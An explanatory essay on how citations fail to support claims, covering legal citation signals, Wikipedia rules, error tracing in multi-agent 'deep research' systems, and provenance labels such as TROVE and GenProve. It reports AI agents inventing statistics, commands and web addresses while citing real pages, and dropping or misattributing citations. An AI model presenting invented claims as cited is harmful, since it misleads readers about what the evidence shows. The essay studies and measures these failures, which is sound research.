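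Editors can also use models to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules, but this carries a similar risk. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a translation project that has introduced penalties for adding content that fails verification. Members who get four justified warnings for this within six months now lose their editing rights if they do it again.

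The guideline is hard to enforce because nobody can prove that a model wrote a given sentence. Under it, editors should not punish anyone for style alone and should consider whether the text complies with the older policies. So in doubtful cases, somebody still has to check the sources.

### Labelling the step or banning it

The legal system can let writers draw conclusions because other people have strong reasons to check them. The opposing lawyer gains by finding a bad citation, the judge has to decide whether the argument holds, and the lawyer who signed the brief can be fined or suspended. Lawyers also need to draw inferences, because new disputes hardly ever have exactly the same facts as old ones. A lawyer who could only repeat what earlier courts had stated would often have nothing to argue.

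Wikipedia has no opposing lawyer to check its citations. A volunteer may check a sentence within minutes or never, and most readers won't check it. Because Wikipedia bans new conclusions, volunteers can check whether the source contains the statement without having to judge whether an argument is sound.

Neither citation signals nor Wikipedia's rule against original research ensures that a claim matches its source. The motion in *An v. Archblock* would have been just as wrong with *see* in front of *Terramar*, and Wikipedia's rule didn't stop students from posting articles that broke it in nearly every sentence. In both cases, people found the errors only by reading the sources.

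Wikipedia's rule would spare readers of AI answers the hardest checks, but it would also rule out many of the answers people want. An employee who asks a chatbot about parental leave needs a conclusion about their own case, which no document states. Labelling the inference, as legal signals do, suits that question better, provided the label is in plain words, since few people outside the law know what *cf.* means. A chatbot could write, "The policy gives leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service. You have 18 months, so you qualify if you work full-time." This serves the same purpose as *see* with a parenthetical. The employee can look up the first sentence in the policy and already knows whether the rest is true.

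## Reports by research agents and the citations that fail to support them

Research agents, which several companies sell as "deep research", take a question, search the web many times and produce a long report with citations. They often write the final text without the cited pages in their input, unlike a chatbot that is given a leave policy and answers questions about it. The work usually passes between several programs, each running a language model with its own instructions. Developers call each of these programs an agent too.

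Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe how research agents usually divide the work. A searcher fetches web pages and condenses them. A researcher turns the condensed texts into notes with citations. An orchestrator assigns tasks, merges the notes, and drafts and edits the report. A sentence in the report is therefore often a summary of a summary, and mistakes can enter at any stage.

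### How a claim changes on the way into a report

One of the runs that Hirsch and colleagues traced covered the United States Space Force and its new office for operations between the Earth and the Moon. ("SSA" in the table stands for space situational awareness, or keeping track of objects in space.)

| Stage | What the text contained |
|---|---|
| Web pages | News of the office and of an engine test for Oracle-M, a tracking system, but no commitment to put data into joint databases |
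| Search summary | The test "confirmed" that the data would go into joint databases |
| Researcher's note | "The office will integrate SSA data into joint databases", with links to two articles |
| Final report | "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases", with links to three articles |

The search summary introduced the false claim, and the later steps repeated it accurately. A reader who follows the links will find three real articles on the right subject and will have to read them all to learn that none mentions the plan.

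Condensing can also make an error harder to spot. In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling when Google's cloud software adds machines, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. An engineer who tried those commands would soon have found the error, but the orchestrator shortened the procedure to a vague phrase about "scheduled bounds on node pools" and kept the link.

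Sometimes only the citation is wrong. A researcher credited figures for how much pension funds invest in infrastructure to an OECD survey that didn't support them. The figures had come from other documents. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation. A reader who opened the survey might conclude that the figures were made up.

### Tracing an error to the step that caused it

Readers can compare only the final sentence with the cited page, but Hirsch and colleagues had the systems' logs, so they could compare each agent's output with its input. For each sentence, a language model (GPT-5 mini) copied the passages in the input that supported it, and software confirmed that those passages appeared there. The method then applied four tests in order and stopped at the first failure.

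| Test | Error if the sentence fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the passages support the sentence? | Hallucination | The orchestrator added details about food safety in Japan that were not in its notes |
| Do they still support it without the passages that have no citation? | Uncited input reliance | A claim about financial models came partly from an uncited remark in a note |
| Does the sentence have a citation? | Uncited output | The orchestrator reworded a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the link |
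| Do its citations cover the passages it needs? | Insufficient citations | A researcher cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment and for a percentage that the release doesn't contain |

The method traces an error by starting with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support and checking whether the orchestrator made a mistake. If it didn't, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passages, and continues until it finds an error or reaches a web page.

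The researchers ran 20 questions through the three systems that led a ranking of open-source research agents in May 2026. The table gives each system's citation coverage for sentences that needed a citation.

| System | Citation coverage | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that began elsewhere | Hallucinations as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | Researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | 31% |
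| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | Reporter, which writes the first draft, 47.4% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | None | 95% |

A separate test of each agent's output in AI-Q found mistakes in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences and 70.8% of the researcher's, although tracing the report's errors makes the orchestrator look like the weak point. The results differ partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because the tracing begins at the end and stops at the first error. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a claim that the researcher invented, the error is assigned to the orchestrator and the invention isn't counted. The orchestrator therefore did something wrong in the 84.7% of cases traced to it, but earlier steps may have gone wrong too.

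Agents that condensed one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's page summaries had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's search summaries, which merge several pages. The systems use different models, so merging may not explain the whole gap. TrajectoryKit runs on a small open model throughout, and its orchestrator often cited a real source for an invented statistic.

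Most errors by AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation mistakes, where the agent had support for a claim but didn't cite it properly. MS-Agent sometimes cited internal notes that readers can't open, using codes such as "02e74b". From the report alone, readers can't tell a claim whose citation was lost from a claim the agent invented.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q, using 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researchers' notes raised coverage from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Adding a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation raised coverage to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The coverage figures have standard errors of three to four points, so a gain of five points could be due to chance. The rise in precision from using extracts is stronger evidence,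 and it is plausible because extracts remove one round of summarising.

### Missing pages, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims

A reader without the logs may find that a cited page doesn't exist, that it is about something else, or that it is about the right subject but doesn't support the claim. Each of these failures takes more work to detect than the one before it.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited web addresses open. When one failed, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed the address as invented if they found none. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, and a reader can check the claim against it. Across ten systems, most of them from 2024 and 2025, 5% to 18% of addresses failed to open, and 3% to 13%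 were classed as invented.

Rao and colleagues would count a real page as invented if it disappeared before anyone archived it, which pushes their rates of invention up, although they describe those rates as lower bounds. They also report that research agents invented 10.7% of addresses, against 4.8% for chatbots with a single search step. The gap comes from Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots.

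Broken links are also the easiest of these failures to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether web addresses work, the share of broken links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models ended below 1%. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because the site blocks automated visitors, but most of those sampled were live. A much weaker model ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that had failed it.

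An AI-generated reference can point to a real paper but get some of its details wrong. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 for references on orthopaedic treatments and received 2,736. About 7% were made up, but only 49% were right in every detail. The most common error, in 37% of references, was a wrong identification number in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. A reader who looks up a wrong number may find an unrelated paper.

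Faulty identifiers also cause citation errors in papers by human authors. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a fault in the system that links articles to their permanent identifiers. The fault led thousands of unrelated studies to cite one paper.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured all three failures in reports by 14 models. Software tested each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the subject of the sentence and whether it supported the facts. The table shows six of the models. The last column is the on-topic share minus the supported share, which assumes that any page that supports a claim is also on topic.

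| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts | On topic but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

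Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. With GPT-5.4, nearly half of the citations led to a relevant page that, according to the judge, didn't support the sentence. A reader who clicked a few links and saw relevant pages would have been wrongly reassured.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model. In a passage about how seismic waves weaken near the boundary between the Earth's mantle and core, the agent claimed that the minerals there cause the weakening, but cited work that relates it to temperature. The source and the claim share technical terms and numbers, so a search for either would seem to confirm the citation. To notice the error, a reader has to follow the source's explanation and see that it differs from the agent's.

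Searching before writing helps. *MagTrace* (2026) tested a system that collects findings on magnetic materials. Without a search, 17% of the cited abstracts that a judge model could read contradicted the claim they were cited for. The share was 5% with one search and 7% with a full agent.

Citations can become less reliable when a model searches more. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of times two models could use their search tools. Between 2 and 150 uses, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Some of it may come from their scoring, which compares a sentence with each cited page separately and so fails sentences that need two pages together. Such sentences are probably more common in reports that draw on more pages.

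How much of each source the model sees also affects whether its citations support its claims. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, ran a small model on a laptop and gave it between 400 and 1,500 characters from each paper its search had found. With more text, the share of claims that the cited paper supported rose from 45% to 58%. The model still cited only about 40% of the papers it should have, because the search had missed most of the others. Dropping, rewriting or re-citing weak claims in the finished text also raised support, but the text then cited fewer of the right papers.

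### How automatic checkers reach a verdict

Nearly all the support rates above come from software, because these studies involve thousands of citations, too many to check by hand. Graduate students took about ten minutes to check each of the 50 sentences that Hirsch and colleagues gave them, even though they only had to compare the sentences with the agents' notes.

A checker first splits the text into sentences or single claims, which loses context. One sentence in an AI-Q report begins "It also documents", and a checker given only that sentence can't identify what "it" refers to. The checker also has to match citations to claims. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation could fail for a sentence it was never meant to support.

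The checker then compares each claim with its source. Some checkers use an entailment model, a fairly small program that developers train on pairs of texts to estimate the probability that one entails the other. Chaganti used one that divides the source into short passages, scores the claim against each and keeps the highest score. A score of at least 0.5 counted as support, and moving that threshold to 0.3 or 0.7 changed the rates but not the conclusions. This design has trouble with claims that combine facts from distant parts of the source. If George Harrison's date of birth is in one passage and the album's date is in another, neither passage alone entails his age at the time.

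Other checkers prompt a large language model with the claim, the source and instructions for judging whether the source supports the claim. The verdict depends on those instructions. Hirsch and colleagues adapted instructions that define "fully supported" as support for "most information in the statement". Their coverage figures would probably be even lower under the rule used by Rashkin and colleagues, which requires support for all of the information.

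The measured share of unsupported citations also depends on which AI model judges them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in answers to open biomedical questions. It found that 37% fully supported the claim and 47% partly did. The share that didn't support it at all was 15.9% with GLM as the judge and 10.6% with Claude Opus. Onweller and colleagues list other known weaknesses of such judges, which can favour longer texts, their own output, or answers in certain positions. They reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand but don't report how often they agreed with them.

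Hirsch and colleagues report that their method chose the same label as people for 76% of the 50 sentences. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 between two people. There were six labels, so some disagreements were about the type of error and not whether there was one. With so few sentences, the true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%.

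Newer checkers may be much better. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers changed some of a paper's citations to point to the wrong source. In all three repetitions, their checker caught every altered citation and raised no false alarms on the unchanged ones. But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Rao and colleagues mention another tool that was 97% accurate on generated test cases and 90% accurate on real ones.

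Even a good checker can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose that 8 of every 100 citations are bad and that a checker correctly classifies 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It will flag about 7 bad citations and 9 good ones, so more than half of its flags are false and the error rate it reports is about 16% instead of 8%. If half of the citations were bad, the same checker would report the correct rate of 50%. This kind of checker error is therefore unlikely to explain a very high failure rate, but a low rate could easily be off by a factor of two. Readers still need to check the flagged citations themselves.

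### Citations that are correct but did not shape the answer

All of these checkers test only whether a source supports a claim, not whether it contributed to the claim. In 2024, when most evaluations also tested only for support, Wallat and colleagues proposed calling a citation faithful only if the system had retrieved the document and the document both supported the statement and had a causal effect on it.

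They tested this by planting phrases from a model's own answers in other passages, and found that citations often moved to the planted phrases. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control and also asked whether training could stop this. They tested three research agents that developers had trained from the same small model by rewarding correct answers. The agents moved their citations about as often as the original model did, and one did so slightly more. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. The result isn't surprising, since the rewards depended on the answers and the searches and never on the citations. It applies only when the agents work from fixed passages, because the researchers had switched off the agents' own searching.

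Khan and Bhuyan also point out that a passage contains part of the answer once someone adds the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to it, so a model that cites the passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often that explanation fits.

A reader who opens a cited page to confirm a single fact, such as the capital of Germany, only needs the page to support that fact. In one of the AI-Q errors, the orchestrator added details about food safety in Japan that were in none of its notes, so the tracing method classified them as a hallucination. But some of those details were on the page the orchestrator cited, where a reader who looked would have found them.

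Where an answer came from matters more when a reader wants to know what the evidence as a whole shows. An agent that takes an answer from memory and then looks for pages that support it could supply ten accurate citations and miss a study that refutes the answer. Checking the citations would not reveal the omission, so the reader would have to search for opposing evidence or look in the agent's log to see what it searched for and when.

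The origin of the text also affects what a spot check can show. Suppose a reader checks five of a report's fifty citations and all five support their claims. If the agent wrote the whole report from its sources, that is some evidence that the other forty-five do too. If it wrote partly from memory, the five may happen to be for well-known facts, and the citations for obscure ones may be much worse.

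### How often people misreport the works they cite

Human authors make the same kind of mistake. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked some 32,000 references in medical texts against the works cited. Researchers in this field call any such reference a "quotation", even without quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong. In one serious case, a paper said that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, keep their immediate memory, but the sources it cited didn't mention the syndrome. In a minor case, a paper referred to "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

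The rate hasn't improved since the first studies in the 1980s, and a journal's prestige doesn't predict it well. Individual studies vary widely, and a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The overall estimate is probably low, because many studies counted references without counting how often each paper used them, and Baethge and Jergas filled in the missing counts in a way that lowers the error rate.

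The 16.9% for medical references is only roughly comparable with the 23% to 61% of citations that failed for the commercial models tested by Onweller and colleagues. People judged the medical references, usually two of them independently, while a language model judged the web citations and uncertain cases counted as failures. The medical total also includes references that cite a review article for an earlier study's finding, which would pass a support check. Allowing for these differences, the best model could be close to the human rate, but they seem too small to explain a failure rate above 50%.

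People also pass errors along. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) gives the example of a short 1980 letter about opioid addiction, which later authors often cited without mentioning that it covered only hospital patients. Once a paper misreports a source, other writers may copy the claim and the reference without opening the original, much as AI-Q's orchestrator copied the pension figures.

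A research agent that reads such a paper can repeat the error. If the agent summarises the paper accurately and cites it, checking the agent's sentence against the cited page won't reveal the mistake. To find it, a reader has to follow the paper's own reference back to the original study.

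## Attempts to label each sentence with its relation to the source

Most checkers that researchers use on cited reports only test whether a source supports a claim. Since 2025, some researchers have tried to make software also label *how* the source supports it, much as lawyers do by hand with signals such as *see*. With such a label, a reader could tell a copied sentence from a conclusion before opening the source. But software needs labelled examples to learn from, so people first have to agree on the labels.

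### TROVE's four labels

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sets a task in which a program gets a text and its source documents. For each sentence of the text, the program has to find the source sentences and label its relation to each. "Quotation" means a full or partial copy, "compression" a summary, and "inference" a conclusion drawn from the source. "Other" covers the remaining cases, such as a sentence that contradicts its source.

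One example is a summary of news stories about womb transplants in Sweden. It begins by claiming that a medical team in Gothenburg "has successfully transferred embryos to four of nine women". This sentence has two links. One is labelled "compression" and goes to a doctor's remark that the team has "already begun transferring embryos into four of the women". The other goes to a sentence that introduces the doctor as a professor at Gothenburg University. It is labelled "inference", presumably because a reader has to work out that the team is based where the professor works.

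The labels therefore apply to the links rather than to the whole sentence. A reader who sees "compression" and "inference" beside one sentence still has to work out which part each label covers. "Successfully" also seems stronger than "begun", and neither label shows this.

Zhu and colleagues took their 720 texts, half in English and half in Chinese, from three public collections of summaries and answers. They acknowledge that the dataset contains no hallucinations, because they didn't use text newly generated by a language model. TROVE can therefore test whether a program distinguishes kinds of support, but not whether it notices missing support.

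### How well people agreed on the labels

To label each sentence, the researchers first had three search programs each pick the ten source sentences closest to it, and kept those that at least two programs had found. GPT-4o then decided which of these were real sources and chose among ten detailed labels, such as "fusion" and "reordering", which the researchers merged into the final four. Finally, eight graduate students corrected the results and searched the documents for anything GPT-4o had missed. For a sentence about a digital library, for example, it had missed the source sentences that mention 12,000 books and a digital reading machine.

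The students spent about 510 hours on 5,199 sentences, or nearly six minutes per sentence, even though they had a draft to work from. For a tenth of the texts, the researchers compared different students' work. The table shows how closely the students agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Texts | Agreement on the source sentences | Agreement on the label |
|---|---|---|
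| Chinese, one document | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| English, one document | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Chinese, several documents | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| English, several documents | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the process is reliable, but the agreement on labels is only moderate. It may also be inflated, because every student started from GPT-4o's draft, and any two who left the same label unchanged would count as agreeing. The disagreement also limits what software can achieve, because if careful people choose different labels for the same link, even a better model can't match all of them.

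### Inferences that GPT-4o labelled as compression

The researchers tested 11 models, none newer than 2024. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best overall, when a search program had first narrowed down the source sentences. It scored 65 out of 100 for finding the sources, but only 39 when it also had to label the relation correctly.

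GPT-4o's errors show which labels are hard to tell apart. Given the same help from search and 672 links that the annotators had labelled as inference, it labelled 299 correctly and 311 as compression. It also mislabelled 533 quotations as compression.

A reader does a little unnecessary work when a quotation is labeled a compression. Labeling an inference a compression is worse, because a reader who trusts the label will look for omitted details instead of testing the sentence's reasoning.

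Some of this confusion may come from the instructions. The prompt for the models defined inference as relying on information that the document implies but doesn't state. The annotators' manual, which is in Chinese, also counted a sentence as inference if it was less specific than its source. If the source has "The cat sat on the mat" and the text has "An animal sat on the mat", the manual would label that an inference. A model could reasonably label it a compression, since it contains less information than its source. A newer model with the same prompt might choose the same label and be marked wrong.

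### GenProve and the labels a model gives itself

In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label its links to the sources as it writes, whereas TROVE's programs label a text that already exists. After each sentence of an answer, the model adds one or more triples, each with a document number, a sentence number and a relation. The numbering starts at zero, so (0, 0, Inference) after "Twice as many patients improved on the drug" marks that sentence as an inference from the first sentence of the first document. The researchers kept TROVE's labels except "other", which they considered too rare and too vague to train on.

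The training data, ReFInE, comes from an existing collection of questions with long answers and several source documents. GPT-4o proposed the triples, and three people removed unusable examples. Three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and that the labels were right. About 59% of the labels are quotation, 25% inference and 16% compression. An average answer has between seven and eight triples, which is a lot to read.

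Wei and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate the labelled answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and a formula rewards the better ones. The reward has two parts:

- The content part matches each sentence the model wrote with the most similar sentence in a reference answer and measures how much wording they share.
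- The provenance part takes each reference sentence, finds the most similar sentence the model wrote, and compares their triples using F1.

F1 is 2PR / (P + R). P is precision, the share of the model's triples that are right, and R is recall, the share of the right triples that the model gave. Suppose the reference answer about the invented drug trial includes the sentence "Twice as many patients aged 60 to 75 improved on the drug", and the model writes the same sentence:

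| Reference triples | The model's triples | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, Inference) | (0, 0, Compression) | No, wrong label |
| (0, 1, Quotation) | (0, 1, Quotation) | Yes |
| | (1, 3, Quotation) | No, not in the reference |

One of the model's three triples is correct, so P is 1/3. The model's output includes one of the two correct triples, so R is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. The model's first triple links to the right sentence but has the wrong label, so it counts as wrong, just as a link to the wrong sentence would. If the model had labelled it "Inference", P would be 2/3, R would be 1 and F1 would be 0.8.

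Neither part of the reward measures whether the source supports what the model wrote. If the model had written "Three times as many patients", the sentence would still be similar enough to the reference to get the same provenance score, and its content score would fall only slightly because most of the words would still match.

Nearly all of the model's improvement at labeling its links came from imitation, which raised the overall F1 from 32.5 for the original Qwen3-8B to 50.5. Reinforcement learning then raised F1 only to 51.2, but it increased an AI judge's combined rating of the answers and their links from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5.

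### Scores for each relation

The researchers compared GenProve with 14 other models, the newest of them from 2025. The table gives F1 by relation for six of the 15 models.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.8 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.5 | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
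| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

The models' F1 scores are much lower for compression and inference than for quotation. Wei and colleagues describe the result as a "reasoning gap", in which models handle quotation well and struggle with inference. That description only partly fits the scores. GenProve, Gemma and GLM-4.5, which have the highest averages across the three relations, all did worse on compression than on inference. So did eight of the fifteen models. Compression is the rarest label in ReFInE, so GenProve had the fewest examples of it to learn from.

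The human ratings fit the paper's account better. In an appendix to the preprint, Wei and colleagues report that three experts rated GenProve's links 4.16 out of 5 for quotation, 2.57 for compression and 1.94 for inference. Whether compression or inference is harder therefore depends on the measure.

The same ratings are a reason to distrust small differences in F1. The experts rated GPT-5's links higher than GLM-4.5's (3.17 against 2.90), although GPT-5's overall F1 was much lower (17.9 against 44.6). F1 gives no credit for a triple that differs from the reference, even if a reader would find it just as helpful. Unlike the other models, GenProve was also trained on ReFInE and learned its conventions, so its lead probably overstates how much better it is at explaining its sources.

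A follow-up, *VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied the same three labels to pictures of document pages. A model answered questions about scientific papers, drew a box around each piece of evidence and labeled how the evidence supported the answer. It scored 75.7 for finding the right pages and 53.2 for the right sections, but only 5.5 on the measure that combines precise locations with labels. A correct label on a badly drawn box probably earns nothing, so the last score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from wrong labels.

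### Where the definitions disagree

The labels in TROVE, GenProve and VisProve differ slightly in meaning, even within a single paper, although Junnan Zhu worked on all three. The table applies two sets of definitions from TROVE and one from GenProve to the sentences about the drug trial. Nobody has annotated these sentences, so the table gives the label that each definition seems to require.

| Claim | Relation as defined at the start | TROVE, main text | TROVE, annotators' manual | GenProve, task definition |
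|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of 120 patients given the drug, 40 improved." | Quotation | Quotation | Quotation | Quotation |
| Of the 120 who took the drug, 40 got better. | Paraphrase | Compression | Quotation | Quotation |
| More patients improved on the drug than on placebo. | Compression | Compression | Compression | Compression |
| Twice as many improved on the drug. | Deduction | Inference | Inference | Inference |
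| The drug helps older people. | Induction | Inference | Inference | Inference, if the annotator accepts it |

Paraphrase counts as compression in the main text of TROVE but as quotation in its manual. In the womb transplant example, Zhu and colleagues follow the manual. They label the summary's "wouldn't say if any of the women are pregnant" as quotation, though the source has "He would not say whether any of the women were pregnant at the moment".

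GenProve's task definition allows a quotation to "closely paraphrase" its source. The rules for its experts are stricter and allow only small grammatical changes, such as a different tense or word order. Even under those rules, a sentence labeled "quotation" may not use the source's exact words. A journalist who relied on the label to add quotation marks could repeat Ars Technica's mistake.

"Inference" is an even broader label. It covers both "Twice as many improved on the drug", a deduction that readers can check with one division, and "The drug helps older people", an induction that they may have to check by searching for other trials. In TROVE, the label also covers "expansion", where a sentence adds new details to the source's content. In GenProve, it covers commonsense conclusions that "extend but do not contradict the given evidence". Readers most need to know whether a claim could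 be false even though its source is true, and they can't learn this from the label "inference".

A label can also make a false sentence look like the result of reasoning. One sample answer from ReFInE says that five footballers share the record for Premier League hat-tricks, with eleven each. According to the source sentences it cites, only Alan Shearer and Sergio Agüero have eleven, while Robbie Fowler has nine and Thierry Henry and Michael Owen have eight each. The answer is labelled as inference, but it doesn't follow from those sentences. The paper presents it as a model example, although the experts' check should have removed it.

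### A proposal that starts from the reader

Sarkar and colleagues instead propose choosing labels based on what readers need, then testing whether people and software can apply them. They support this partly with the opening example, in which four commercial systems gave the revenue of an invented company, Acme Corporation. The table shows how each answer relates to its source and what the reader still has to check.

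| Answer | Relation to the report | What the reader still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "$847.2 million" | Quotation of the figure alone | Whether the figure is for the right quarter |
| "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" | Quotation with some context | The same |
| "Total revenue was over $847 million" | Compression | Whether the missing $0.2 million matters |
| "Revenue in Q2 2025 was US$ 847.2 million" | Paraphrase that depends on assumptions | Whether "revenue" means total revenue |

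The last answer also changes "$" to "US$", which assumes that Acme doesn't report in Canadian or Australian dollars. Under GenProve's task definition, this answer could count as a quotation because its wording is so close to the source. The label would then reassure the reader about the one answer with hidden assumptions.

Sarkar and colleagues also consider the question "Is Acme doing well?", which no single sentence in the report can answer. A model has to select either the growth in revenue or phrases such as "strong performance" as evidence, and turn the company's description of itself into a verdict. A binary check might pass the result, but a shareholder and an employee worried about layoffs could mean different things by "doing well".

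They suggest drawing the labels from earlier work on argument and language, starting with Stephen Toulmin and Paul Grice. In Toulmin's model, a *warrant* links the evidence (the *grounds*) to the claim. An argument may also have *backing* for the warrant, a *qualifier* such as "probably", and a *rebuttal* that names exceptions. In the drug trial, the claim could be that the drug helps people in their sixties, and the grounds would be the 40 and 20 patients who improved. The warrant is that other people in their sixties respond as these patients did. Random assignment, if the trial had used it, would help rule out other explanations for the difference, and a rebuttal might be "unless they have kidney disease". An interface that displayed these parts would show readers the premise to question, which a label such as "inference" doesn't do by itself.

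Grice, a philosopher of language, explained how people can mean more than their words literally say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating by giving enough relevant information and not misleading them. If someone says that Acme's revenue was "over $847 million", listeners take it to be close to that figure. The sentence would also be literally true if revenue were $2 billion, but no cooperative speaker would put it that way. Grice called this kind of unstated message a conversational implicature.

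Sarkar and colleagues want a category for content that a document doesn't entail but that a reader could infer from it in context. Grice's account also explains why quoting only the drug group's result misleads readers in a way that a label for the sentence's literal meaning would miss. Readers assume that a cooperative writer would have mentioned the placebo group if it affected how to interpret that result.

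One proposal includes two tests for any list of labels: trained annotators must be able to tell the categories apart reliably, and the difference must matter for some practical use, such as an interface for readers. The researchers would begin with a long list from the literature, merge categories until the list passed both tests, and write a guide with examples and counterexamples. People would then label a sample, and the labels they confused would show where the guide needed work.

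TROVE's results suggest that the first test is hard to pass even with only four labels. The distinction between deduction and induction should easily pass the second test, because they need very different checks. But neither TROVE nor GenProve measured whether annotators can tell the two apart.

The proposal leaves several difficulties open:

- A sentence may contain several claims. Splitting it makes each claim easier to label, but can remove the context that gives a claim its meaning.
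- The evidence may be spread over several passages, some of which conflict. A label could apply to a single passage, to a set of passages or to something more complex that records the conflict.
- What counts as a fair inference may differ between law, medicine and science, so labels that work in one field may not work in another.
- Better instructions may not make AI judges reliable enough to apply the labels. Sarkar and colleagues cite research in which even very detailed ones brought the judges only slightly closer to people's judgments.

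The workshop paper includes a drawing of an interface with such labels but reports no test with readers, so it is still unknown whether the labels would make anyone check more carefully.

### The case for a simple verdict

People agree more easily on a yes-or-no verdict. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) gives agreement figures of 0.68 and about 0.74 for the fact-checking datasets FEVER and SciFact, whose annotators decided whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Agreement on TROVE's labels was only 0.49 to 0.62. The comparison is loose because the texts and annotators were different, but the difference is in the expected direction.

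People also seem to agree on the broad verdict when they disagree on its details. For *SimInter* (2026), a project that simulates users of recommendation systems, three annotators compared 105 claims with their evidence and chose among four grades of support. In 32% of the comparisons between two annotators, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". But any two annotators were within one grade 97% to 98% of the time. The grades measured the degree of support rather than the kind, but people would probably also find it harder to agree on fine distinctions between kinds than on broad ones.

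A verdict also leads directly to a decision about what to do with the claim. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) describes a system that checks a draft by having a model decide whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it, is missing or is mixed. The system lets supported claims through and returns the rest to the author. An author with 200 claims to check might have to look at only 20. An author can't decide from a label such as "compression" whether a claim needs another look, because a compression can be harmless or badly misleading.

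The result is also easier to show. Most readers understand a tick or a warning, but a set of labels needs explaining, and even lawyers misuse *see* after years of practice. A wrong label may also do more harm than no label. Wei and colleagues warn that labels on every sentence could make readers strongly trust an answer, even though a correct label doesn't guarantee that the sentence is accurate.

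The weakness of the simple verdict is that it lets through claims an author ought to reconsider. If a model labels "The drug helps older people" as supported, for example, nobody looks at it again. More consistent verdicts wouldn't help, because everyone could agree on a loose standard of support.

A stricter question would fix much of this without many labels. Instead of asking whether the source supports the claim, a checker could ask whether the claim could be false even if everything in the source is true. The answer is still yes or no, but it separates "Twice as many improved on the drug" from "The drug helps older people". Software could mark exact quotations separately, by searching for the words. A reader would then see three kinds of sentence:

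| Mark | Examples from the drug trial | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "Of 120 patients given the drug, 40 improved." | The words around the quotation |
| Must be true if the source is | More patients improved on the drug; twice as many improved | What the sentence left out, and any calculation |
| Could be false even if the source is true | The drug helps older people; the drug is worth prescribing | Who was in the trial, other evidence and unstated premises |

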